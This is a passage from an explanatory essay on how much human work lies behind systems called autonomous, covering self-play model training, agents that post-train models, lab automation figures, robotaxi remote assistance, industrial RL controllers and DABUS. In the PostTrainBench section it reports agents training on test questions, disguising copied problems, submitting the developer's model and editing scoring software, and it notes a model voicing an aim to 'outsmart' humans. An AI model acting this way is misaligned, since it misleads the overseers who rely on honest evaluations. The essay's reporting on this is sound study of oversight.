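If the solver gets a problem right in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. If the solver is right six times, the proposer earns 0.25, and if it is right every time or never, the proposer earns nothing. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy and the proposer has to find harder ones, so the reward works as a self-adjusting curriculum.

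Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter language model that another company had already trained on text and code. Further training raised its average score on a set of coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had been trained on problems that people had collected. The gain in mathematics was larger than the gain in coding, although every problem in the further training was about code.

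Whether this counts as "zero data" depends on which stages of training are included. The paper applies the term only to the later stage. Before that stage, the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, without which it couldn't have written a working program. Hardly anyone wrote that text to train a machine, so its writers arguably weren't acting as trainers, but the training still required their text and somebody to choose which of it to use.

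The researchers chose the reward formula and the three kinds of problem, all in Python. The formula favours problems of the right difficulty but ignores whether they are worth solving, so a proposer could earn full reward for pointless puzzles about reversing lists. The improvement on outside tests is evidence that this didn't happen here, but people had to write those tests. In a run with a different base model, the researchers also found that the model had stated an aim to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans", and they concluded that such training still needs oversight.

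### A learning rule found by machine

People wrote the learning algorithm in both of these projects. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a project in which a machine found the learning algorithm too.

A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm tells the agent what to predict, such as the total reward it can expect from here, and how to change its behaviour when a prediction turns out wrong. Researchers have spent decades refining such rules by hand. Oh and colleagues left most of the rule blank and let a second network, called the meta-network, fill it in:

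1. A population of agents plays many different games. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs sets of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. The meta-network reads a stretch of play, consisting of the agent's outputs, the rewards it received and whether the game ended. For each output it produces a target, which is what the agent should have output instead.
3. Each agent adjusts itself to bring its outputs closer to the targets. This is how the agent learns, so the meta-network is in effect the learning rule.
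4. After several rounds of this, a program measures how much reward the agents now collect and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents who follow it will collect more.

This is the same two-level search used in automated tuning, but it searches for a whole learning rule instead of a learning rate. The unassigned numbers acquired a use during the process. Some rose shortly before important events such as a large reward, which suggests that the machine had learned to predict something useful that its designers hadn't specified.

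The researchers used 57 Atari video games to find one training rule. Agents trained with it did better on those games than agents trained with any published rule. The rule also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. The meta-network doesn't take the screen image as input, so its rule can be used in games with different pictures and controls. When the researchers added more varied games to the search, the resulting rule did better on other unfamiliar tasks.

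People still chose the games and decided that a higher score was better. They also designed the meta-network, and its design limits the rules it can express. They kept a few standard predictions from earlier algorithms alongside the blank ones. This work may not need repeating often, because other people can reuse a rule that works on unfamiliar games, much as factories all over the world use the same PID formula.

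The three projects automated different parts of training:

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | Absolute Zero | Discovered learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Program, from its own games | Program, after earlier training on human text | Program, from playing |
| Tasks | People | Program, within three types that people chose | People |
| Learning algorithm | People, with some automatic tuning | People | Program, within a design by people |
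| Compute budget | People | People | People |
| Evaluator | People, who supplied the rules of Go | People, who chose the interpreter and the reward formula | People, who chose the game scores |
| Decision to stop | People | People | People |

Machines did some of the work in each of the first three rows, and nothing in the method prevents combining these advances in a single system. The compute is a matter of funding. The remaining requirement is an evaluator, which was easy to obtain in all three cases because people had already made it for another purpose. Go players, for example, had settled how to score their game long before computers existed.

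### Agents that train other models

AI agents are a more general approach, since an agent that can write code can choose the data, the algorithm and the settings together. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well agents do this in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant.

For each job, an agent gets a small base model, the name of a test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. Each agent has 28 separate jobs, one for each combination of four base models and seven tests. The tests cover competition mathematics, school arithmetic, science, programming, medical advice, creative writing and function calling (turning a request into a correctly formed command for another program). The agent may not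 train on the test's questions, change the scoring software or submit a different model.

In one of the logs that Rank and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.5 worked without human help to make a model called Gemma-3-4B better at programming. The base model got none of the first 20 problems right. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove any problems that were also in the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the job hit a time limit with 38% of it done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a shorter run, then had to repair a missing file before it could test the result, which scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained the model once more and the score reached 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62.

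The scores have risen quickly. *TrainExplorer*, which searches a library of research papers for training methods, had the highest average in its comparison in November 2026. The last column of this table, calculated from the published scores, shows the share of the score gap between the untrained models and the developers' own tuned models that each system closed.

| Who did the post-training | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
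|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Nobody, but the model saw a few worked examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

Companies have since released stronger models than these, so the table probably understates what agents can now do.

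Rank and colleagues weight each test by the inverse of the gap between the untrained and official models, so closing the whole gap on any test adds the same amount to the total. TrainExplorer's results varied widely around its 72% average. It closed 108% of the gap in function calling, but only 49% in creative writing and 35% in competition mathematics.

The early part of the gap is the easiest to close. The untrained models got 8.5% on the science test, where guessing among four options would give 25%, largely because they didn't answer in the required format. Showing them a few examples closes a quarter of the overall gap without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow the format, and thought the rest would require harder methods. GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer have passed that point.

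TrainExplorer's lead comes partly from how it organises the work. GLM-5.2, the language model that runs it, scored 31.7 with an ordinary coding tool, so the planning and the one-change-at-a-time experiments added about seven points. Agents by themselves tend to stick to a familiar method. In the March tests, nearly all of them used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and spent their time adjusting the data. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary tool. This variety came partly from people, who had screened the papers in its library by citation counts and the standing of the journals and conferences.

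### Beating the developers on one test

In a few cases, agents tuned models better than the companies that made them. Rank and colleagues report that an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on function calling, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. An agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91% against 84% for the developer's, even though the developer had trained its version to use tools. On the science test, an agent's version of Gemma beat Google's by 33% to 31%. By November, *TrainExplorer* averaged 92% on function calling across all four base models, compared with 85% for the official versions.

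These are real achievements, because the agents had ten hours of chip time and the developers had thousands. But the developers wanted one model that could chat, program, write in several languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agents made a separate model for each test and could let every other ability decay. The agents could also run the test as they worked and see their scores. TrainExplorer submits whichever of its models scored highest during the search, which favours models that happen to suit those particular questions. Comparing results on a single test therefore favours the agents, but their limited chip time puts them at a disadvantage, and there is no obvious way to correct for both.

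Some agents also broke the rules. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect the agents' code for signs of cheating, and they gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. In one set of runs, it flagged five agents a total of 23 times. One agent loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times, with a code comment saying this was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent handed in the developer's finished model after its own attempts had produced garbage.

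Some of the rule-breaking may have been accidental. The function-calling test data sits in a public folder labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to use an OpenAI model to write training examples. Four and a half hours later, after several failures, it used one. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the limited text the agent could keep in view.

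They also suggest that more capable agents are more likely to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in March and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The evidence for this is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6, and no flags. The flags do show that the evaluator needed guarding. In earlier trials, an agent had edited the scoring software to raise its score, and people had to notice this, tighten the instructions and add the inspector.

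When to stop was the one decision the agents were given that they mostly handled badly. They had ten hours, but many stopped much sooner, often after two or three, and longer runs generally scored higher. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before they had used even ten, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. This looks more like a correctable habit than a deep limitation. In Karpathy's autoresearch, by contrast, the agent keeps going until somebody interrupts it. Still, an agent that stops early has judged that more training isn't worthwhile, and here that judgement was usually wrong.

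### What the companies count

Tests with small models and ten-hour limits are very different from how companies build their largest systems. The main evidence about how they build those systems is what the companies publish about themselves. Two figures from autumn 2026 seem to bear directly on whether training still needs people, but they seem to conflict.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people supervised the work Claude led. The estimate is based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models. It appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and was reported in Engadget by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Measurements* also proposes that companies disclose how much of their research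 AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, AI carried out 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of merge requests were fully autonomous. A merge request is a bundle of changes proposed for the shared code. The company counted one as fully autonomous if a person had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The 88% figure is the share of merge requests that did not meet this standard.

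| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | Claude led 26% | A person was needed for 88% |
| Unit | Research and development work | Merge requests |
| AI gets the credit if | It led the work under supervision | A person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions |
| How the company decided | Its own models rated the work | It counted the rounds |

Subtracting 88 from 100 to get 12% doesn't show that Anthropic's research is twice as automated as Google DeepMind's. Much of AI research, such as choosing an experiment or deciding what a strange result means, isn't coding. A merge request can also be anything from a corrected spelling to a new training method.

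Counting rounds is objective, but it doesn't measure how much a person contributed. If an engineer types "yes", "go on" and "looks good" while an agent rebuilds part of the training software, those three rounds mean the work doesn't count as autonomous. If a colleague spends a week designing an experiment and then sends the agent ten pages of instructions in a single message, which the agent follows, the company counts the result as fully autonomous. Anthropic's raters might get both cases right, because they can consider who had the ideas. But they are models assessing the work of closely related models, and outsiders can't easily tell where they draw the line.

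Depending on the definition, AI's share of the work at Google DeepMind in the same month is either 91.3% or 11.9%. Both figures can be accurate, since a machine may write nearly all the code while a person repeatedly tells it what to change. The same ambiguity affects statements about self-improvement. Google DeepMind said in October that its progress hadn't sped up significantly. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI systems assisting scientists to design, train and debug their successors, which is compatible with people steering most of the changes.

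Independent checking has so far been limited. Some forecasters of full automation rely on the estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff saw a good deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. They could still publish their main conclusions, and they say that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that knowledge of this kind of automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of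 its own risk teams. This would help, especially if one of them applied Anthropic's ratings and Google DeepMind's count to the same sample of work.

The evidence so far suggests that AI does a large and growing share of the training work at these companies, but that people still direct most of it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, one of its earlier models, was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. This is consistent with the 26%, because a model can lead a quarter of the work, probably the quarter that is easiest to specify and check, without being able to take over the rest.

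Even if models could lead all the training work, companies might keep people involved on purpose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that uncertainty about whether AI systems will pursue what their developers intend means "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". For this reason, a person might approve each stage of a training run even if the model could complete it without help. A count of rounds would record her approval in the same way as a correction, so a company could report that most of its work still needed people long after its models could do that work alone.

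## How many people work behind systems called autonomous?

AI companies differ in how they count the people who direct a training run, and driverless car makers also differ in how they count the people behind a trip. Robotaxis are still the easiest case to examine. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely, and he published the replies.

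### Advice and remote driving

A robotaxi that reaches something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at what the car's sensors show, then answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software decides whether to take the suggestion, and it keeps steering and braking throughout. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over the network, so a slow connection can cause a crash.

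Most of the companies told Markey that their staff only give advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's specialists can't drive its trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's assistants can suggest a driving choice or approve a vehicle's proposal that falls outside its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, gives the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter the route.

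Each request from a Waymo car goes to whichever assistant is free, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. Assistants don't watch particular cars, whereas the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash was supposed to watch the road the whole time. A Waymo assistant is roughly on the loop by Hobbs and Li's definition, since she gives guidance while the car acts independently, but out of the loop by Firlej and Taeihagh's, because she can't override the car.

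Tesla told Markey in a letter that a remote operator may take direct control of a car as a last resort, once it is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

A remote assistant's advice can matter as much as direct control of the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The software was driving and could have rejected the advice, but it didn't. Waymo is right that its assistants don't drive, but this doesn't show that their contribution is minor.

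The same report criticises Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where a message typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between car and assistant, compared with 150 in the United States. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous, and the extra 100 milliseconds probably matter little when the assistant needs several seconds to study the scene.

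### How many cars each assistant covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about every 43 cars. The fleet was then driving more than four million miles a week.

The main historical comparison is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Cruise's chief executive said the cars got help 2–4% of the time, and Gizmodo reports that the company later estimated one session every four to five miles. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress.

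| Service | Cars per remote worker | How often cars got help |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese robotaxis, earlier rule | About 3 | No figure |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Every 4 to 5 miles |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43, counting the whole fleet | Company withheld it |
| Tesla, March 2026 | Company withheld it | Company withheld it |

Waymo's ratio overstates how many cars each assistant supports at once, because the fleet includes cars that are charging or parked. The cars drive four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If they average 15 mph, including stops, roughly 1,600 are driving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. That is fairly close to Cruise's ratio, if Cruise counted only cars on the road.

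The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much help the cars can be getting. If all 70 assistants were busy every minute, each with one car, they could help only 4.4% of the moving cars at once. The limit would be about 3% at an average speed of 10 mph and about 6% at 20 mph. The true share must be lower, since Waymo needs spare staff for busy moments and assistants also do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. Human Progress concludes that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations on its own, which must be right if measured by time. But Cruise's 2–4% mostly falls under the same limit, so the staffing figures alone don't show that Waymo's cars need less human help than Cruise's did.

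Only the frequency of requests for remote help could show how much autonomous vehicles rely on people, and all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose it. Waymo called it a trade secret, but said that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey accuses the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and asks federal officials to investigate.

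A raw count of Waymo cars' requests for advice would be hard to interpret, because the cars sometimes send one when they could proceed without an answer. A better figure would be the share of trips that a car couldn't have finished without a person's answer. Waymo logs every exchange, so its engineers could estimate this share by replaying past requests in a simulator and leaving out the answers.

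Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous because the software does all the real-time driving. If "autonomous" means needing no help at run time, a car is autonomous on any trip it completes without using advice, but the service as a whole is not. The cars aren't autonomous in the other two senses, because engineers designed their behaviour and passengers choose where they go.

### Testers, mechanics and cleaners

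Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce. Waymo's letter also mentions professional drivers who validate the technology, mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards and people who prepare cars for passengers, but it gives no total. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about cleaning soiled cars. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which is more than 20 times its number of remote assistants per vehicle.

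Whether to count a cleaner depends on the question. She has no bearing on whether the car drives autonomously, but a human taxi driver usually cleans his own cab, refuels it and notices a strange noise from the brakes. When a company removes the driver, other people have to take over these tasks, much as Bradshaw and colleagues would expect. The work per passenger is also higher than the work per mile suggests. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California with no passenger.

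None of these figures includes the engineers who built the software. Their number matters less as a service grows, because the same software drives every car, while each new depot needs its own cleaners.

### Mindell's forecast, eleven years later

Mindell gave MIT News technical and social reasons for his 2015 forecast that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. He said Google's cars (later Waymo's) would have to identify every nearby object correctly, carry perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches. He also thought people weren't comfortable handing something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He told IEEE Spectrum that he expected fully autonomous vehicles in niches with controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and asked who had demonstrated one that was safer.

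Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Passengers took 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, so a good many people are comfortable riding with the company.

Waymo has now published its own answer to his question about safety. It compared 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, with benchmarks for human drivers. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The comparison depends on a fair benchmark, but the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference.

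Mindell was more accurate about the technology. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101, and a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere but still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets. Federal regulators are also examining whether an earlier software fix worked, because reports of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses continued after it, according to International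 Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

Road crews can change a freeway overnight, and Mindell had warned that people on the spot see things that designers can't easily foresee. In this case the first repair failed, and officials had to step in. The cars could have requested advice, but that helps only if a car detects that it can't interpret a scene.

Whether the forecast is right also depends on what "most successful" means. Carmakers sell millions of cars a year that help a human driver to steer and brake, while Waymo's fleet numbers in the thousands. If success is measured by the number of cars, Mindell hasn't been wrong so far. But he also argued that real systems don't develop toward full autonomy, and the evidence is against him on this. Tesla, which spent years selling driver assistance, now runs cars with nobody at the wheel. Compton (2026),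 in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, gives their total mileage up to July, which is less than Waymo's fleet drives in a day.

Mindell observes more broadly that advanced vehicles still have a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network". This is half right about robotaxis, which have people in the network who advise the car but rarely or never drive it. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, tells The Michigan Engineer (2025) that either a car needs a human driver behind the wheel or it doesn't, and "everything else is nuance". He also places Waymo at Level 4 on the car industry's scale, meaning it drives without human intervention only within specific domains. People choose those domains, and a state agency made them smaller in November.

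### A plasma and a distillation column

Industrial plants are closed to the public, so a learned controller there encounters fewer unexpected conditions. People can prepare such a controller and then let it run without intervening, as a fusion experiment and a chemical plant show.

The TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, uses 19 magnetic coils to hold a plasma hotter than the sun's core away from the walls of a ring-shaped chamber. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) reports replacing these controllers with a single neural network that DeepMind had trained in a simulator. The network reads the magnetic sensors and sets the voltage of every coil 10,000 times a second, which is too fast for a person to take part.

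The network produced several plasma shapes that physicists had asked for, including elongated ones. In one demonstration, it kept the plasma's edge within about a centimetre of its target on average. It also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once throughout a 200-millisecond test. A TCV experiment lasts no more than a few seconds, so these results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform with worn parts or drifting sensors.

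*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes later work on the same machine that improved shape accuracy by up to 65% and cut training time to a third or less. One change was to give the network the accumulated error as an input, the same remedy as the integral term in a PID controller. In 2025 DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a larger tokamak the company is building in Massachusetts.

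Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the algorithm controlled distillation for 35 days without a break at a Japanese chemical plant then owned by JSR. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand, because the process used waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and conventional controllers couldn't keep both product quality and energy use at the levels the company wanted. The product met its standards throughout the trial. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials reported that it had cut steam consumption by about 40% compared with manual control.

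| Human contribution | TCV plasma | Distillation in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Physicists chose the target shapes and currents; researchers turned them into a score | Engineers chose the aims for quality, liquid levels and use of waste heat |
| Limits | Researchers ended a training run when the simulated plasma or coils passed set limits | Engineers relied on safety functions in the plant's existing control system |
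| Simulator | Plasma physicists supplied it, and researchers varied its settings to allow for errors | Engineers trained the controller on a plant simulator and checked it against past operating data |
| Fallback | A conventional controller formed each plasma and held it until a preset handover | The existing control system and the plant's operators |

The researchers at TCV also had to judge which conditions the simulator modelled badly, and they adjusted the rewards and limits to steer the network away from them. The network couldn't have identified those conditions from simulated experience alone, because nothing in the simulation marked them as inaccurate.

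Both controllers meet the first sense of full autonomy, no run-time help, within a period that people set. At TCV, that period began when the conventional controller handed over control and ended within seconds. The 35-day run is stronger evidence because it included changes in the weather, and the year of operation that followed is stronger still. Neither comes close to the second or third sense. The chemical plant also shows that human work can shrink when it moves from run time to design time, because the engineers didn't have to repeat their work every shift, whereas the operators had to keep adjusting the valves.

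### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has also marketed cars that need a driver in terms that suggest autonomy. In July 2022 California's DMV accused it of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both were driver-assistance systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. The DMV also objected to a passage on Tesla's website that described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that it had told customers the systems needed supervision.

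In late 2025 an administrative law judge found for the DMV in its false advertising case against Tesla and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted her findings, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing and avoid a suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it wouldn't suspend the dealer licence, and Tesla went to court to overturn the false advertising finding.

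Tesla's supervised product meets none of the three senses of full autonomy. It fails even the first because the driver must supervise it continuously, which is far more run-time help than a Waymo car gets from a remote assistant. Tesla's driverless robotaxis have a better claim, although remote operators help them when needed. Because Tesla makes both, a buyer could easily take the achievements of one as evidence about the other.

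Markey's office argues that the history of the name "Full Self-Driving" gives the public reason to doubt that Tesla's robotaxis are truly autonomous. Although a misleading name for one product isn't evidence about how another works, it is a fair reason to ask Tesla for the figures it withheld.

### DABUS, the machine named as an inventor

One claim of autonomy that reached the courts concerns an AI system called DABUS. Its creator, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler, applied for patents on a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface, and named DABUS as the only inventor. According to Thaler, he had trained it on general information and it came up with both ideas itself. He says one group of neural networks generates ideas as disturbances alter the connections between them, and another network picks out the new and important ones.

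Patent offices and courts have mostly refused to recognize AI systems as inventors. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023. An Australian judge accepted Stephen Thaler's AI system DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler in January 2025. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an application describes a real invention.

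These rulings are little evidence of what DABUS did, because the British and American courts took Thaler's account as given and decided only what the word "inventor" means in their patent laws. Thaler could have lost even if DABUS had met the strictest definition of autonomy.

In *"AI-Generated Inventions": Time to Get the Record Straight?* (2020), Daria Kim, a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, challenges the factual claim, arguing that the debate about machine inventors rests on a misunderstanding of how the technology works. People formulate the problem, choose a model and its training method, and specify the procedure that turns the computer's input into output. A surprising result doesn't show that the machine acted independently, just as unpredictability didn't show it for Totschnig's machine.

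Kim's argument is strongest for an ordinary engineering search, in which someone asks for a lighter bracket and a program finds one. Thaler could answer that he never asked for a food container, but he built the part of DABUS that selects which ideas matter, and he judged that these two ideas were worth patenting. If DABUS produced many other ideas that he did not pursue, much of the inventive choice was his. Independent researchers could test this by running DABUS on new material, keeping all its output and asking engineers who had not seen Thaler's selection to look for inventions in it.

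DABUS fails the second sense of full autonomy because Thaler designed it. Whether it meets the first depends on how much he did while it was running, and without a full record of those runs, his account is the main evidence. The third sense makes the case interesting, since choosing a problem is close to choosing a goal. But if Thaler's networks supplied the standard for what counted as an important idea, DABUS chose its problems much as Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated agent came to avoid thirst, as a means to something its designer had already decided to value.

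In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed both contributions to be recorded. It accepted a patent application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

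## Does shaping a system in advance amount to controlling it?

The DABUS cases were about who gets credit for what a machine produced. When a machine injures someone, people ask who controlled it and who is responsible for the harm. The people who chose its objective, settings and training are obvious candidates, although they may have finished their work years earlier and had no way to step in.

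### Control by design

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two ways of controlling an autonomous system. A driver with her hands on the wheel has direct control, and so does a supervisor who can override the machine with a button. Indirect control, or control by design, comes from building and testing a system so that people can trust it to behave as they expect. They found both in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government preferred "judgment" to "control", which could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input.

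An American delegation defended this choice of words to other governments with the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommended strikes by reflexively pressing a button. Such an operator, the delegation said, exercises "little, if any, judgment". People who decided carefully beforehand what the weapon may attack could be exercising more. The F-16's ground-collision system is a good example of control by design, because its designers had decades to work out when it should take over, while a supervisor would have to decide in moments.

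Control by design works only if the system does what its designers expect. The directive relies on legal review, tests of hardware and software, and realistic trials. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that a system that keeps learning may respond differently after testing, so nobody can test it exhaustively. They cite a Pentagon study that called existing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

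Predictability isn't enough for control either. A landmine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, but anyone can set it off. If its makers meant it to stop only soldiers, they don't control who it harms.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a theory by adapting a philosophical account of free will and moral responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain its two conditions:

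- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

Tracking depends on what the system's behaviour varies with. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature because it rises and falls with temperature and doesn't respond to humidity. Similarly, a landmine tracks weight. Someone who always takes whichever job pays more is tracking money, even if she says she loves the work. Tracing would fail if, for example, the only person supervising an automated car didn't know the traffic rules.

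Neither condition requires anyone to be present at run time. On this theory, shaping a system in advance can amount to controlling it if the engineer understands the system and has made it respond to the right reasons. Shaping alone isn't enough, since she may have made it respond to the wrong thing or failed to understand what she made.

Critics say that the concept of meaningful human control is ill-defined, does not account for the conditions in which systems operate and gives designers little concrete guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make it more practical with four properties. One is that designers should specify where a system *ought* to operate as well as where it can. For example, people can use a hammer as a weapon, but they ought to use it on nails. Another is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system.

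These properties are still very general and don't specify whose reasons count. The delivery company's reasons favour a fast robot and the pedestrians' reasons favour a slow one, so the robot can't fully track both. Somebody has to settle that conflict before anyone can judge whether the robot is under meaningful human control.

### When a system learns a different goal

Tracking can fail even when people have written the right objective. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program became good at getting past obstacles and reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

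During training in CoinRun, going for the coin and going to the right earned the same reward, so the program couldn't learn from the reward which one mattered. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. It is a different problem from a flawed reward function, because the reward in CoinRun was correct.

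A small game-playing program from 2022 is weak evidence about today's language models. More recent evidence comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI. During much of a language model's training, an automated grader scores its answers. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

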